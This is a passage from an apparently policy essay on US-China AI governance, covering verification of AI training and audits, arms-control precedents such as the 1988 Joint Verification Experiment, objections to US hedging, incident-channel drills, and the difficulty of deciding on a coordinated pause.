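- **Training data:** a developer could prove that it trained a model on the data it declared.
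- **Audits:** cryptographic methods could show that a reported test result is genuine, in some cases without revealing the model.

These methods were at an early stage in 2025, especially those for computing use. They also cover only projects that inspectors know about, so a secret data centre could evade all of them.

Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped settle how to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which the two governments had signed in 1974 but didn't ratify until 1990. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the photographs could show.

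Joint research has risks. An inspector in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it, and an engineer could hide a flaw in the shared tools that would let one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the tools' code and paying outsiders to find flaws. American scientists could do much of the work without China. If they found that nobody could reliably check a limit on AI training, Washington would have good reason not to agree to one.

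### Objections to hedging

Policies that Washington regards as insurance can look hostile from Beijing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented chips. Bessent runs the Treasury, so Chinese officials who use the incident channel will call the department that helped write the chip rule. The regret table leaves out this problem because it is based on the assumption that American policy doesn't affect which reading of China is true.

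So far Beijing has tolerated a good deal of US hedging. It attended the September talks less than two weeks after US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and even though the US trade representative had said chip controls were not on the agenda. Its tolerance may not last if the controls begin to hurt China more.

Another objection is that talks can replace action. Yang remarks that the September summit left AI where it was, as Trump wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the talks to build a common understanding rather than negotiate specific outcomes. That is a sensible way to begin, but officials can spend years building understanding without anyone noticing that nothing has changed.

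It would help if the two governments set deadlines for small tasks, such as naming the people who will answer an alert, agreeing on one example of an incident that both must report, and sending practice messages. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. If Chinese staff answered a monthly drill, Washington would have a working channel and some evidence that Beijing wanted one.

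The hardest objection to answer is that some decisions require a judgment about China. Most of these policies barely change the pace of AI development, so they are fairly safe however seriously China takes AI risk. A pause is different because its value depends heavily on whether China would pause too, and officials would have to decide how likely that must be to justify pausing. Better verification would lower that threshold, but it may take years to develop. If Amodei is right to fear a disaster within a year, waiting for better verification means racing in the meantime, and officials would have to decide on a pause with roughly the evidence about China that they have today.
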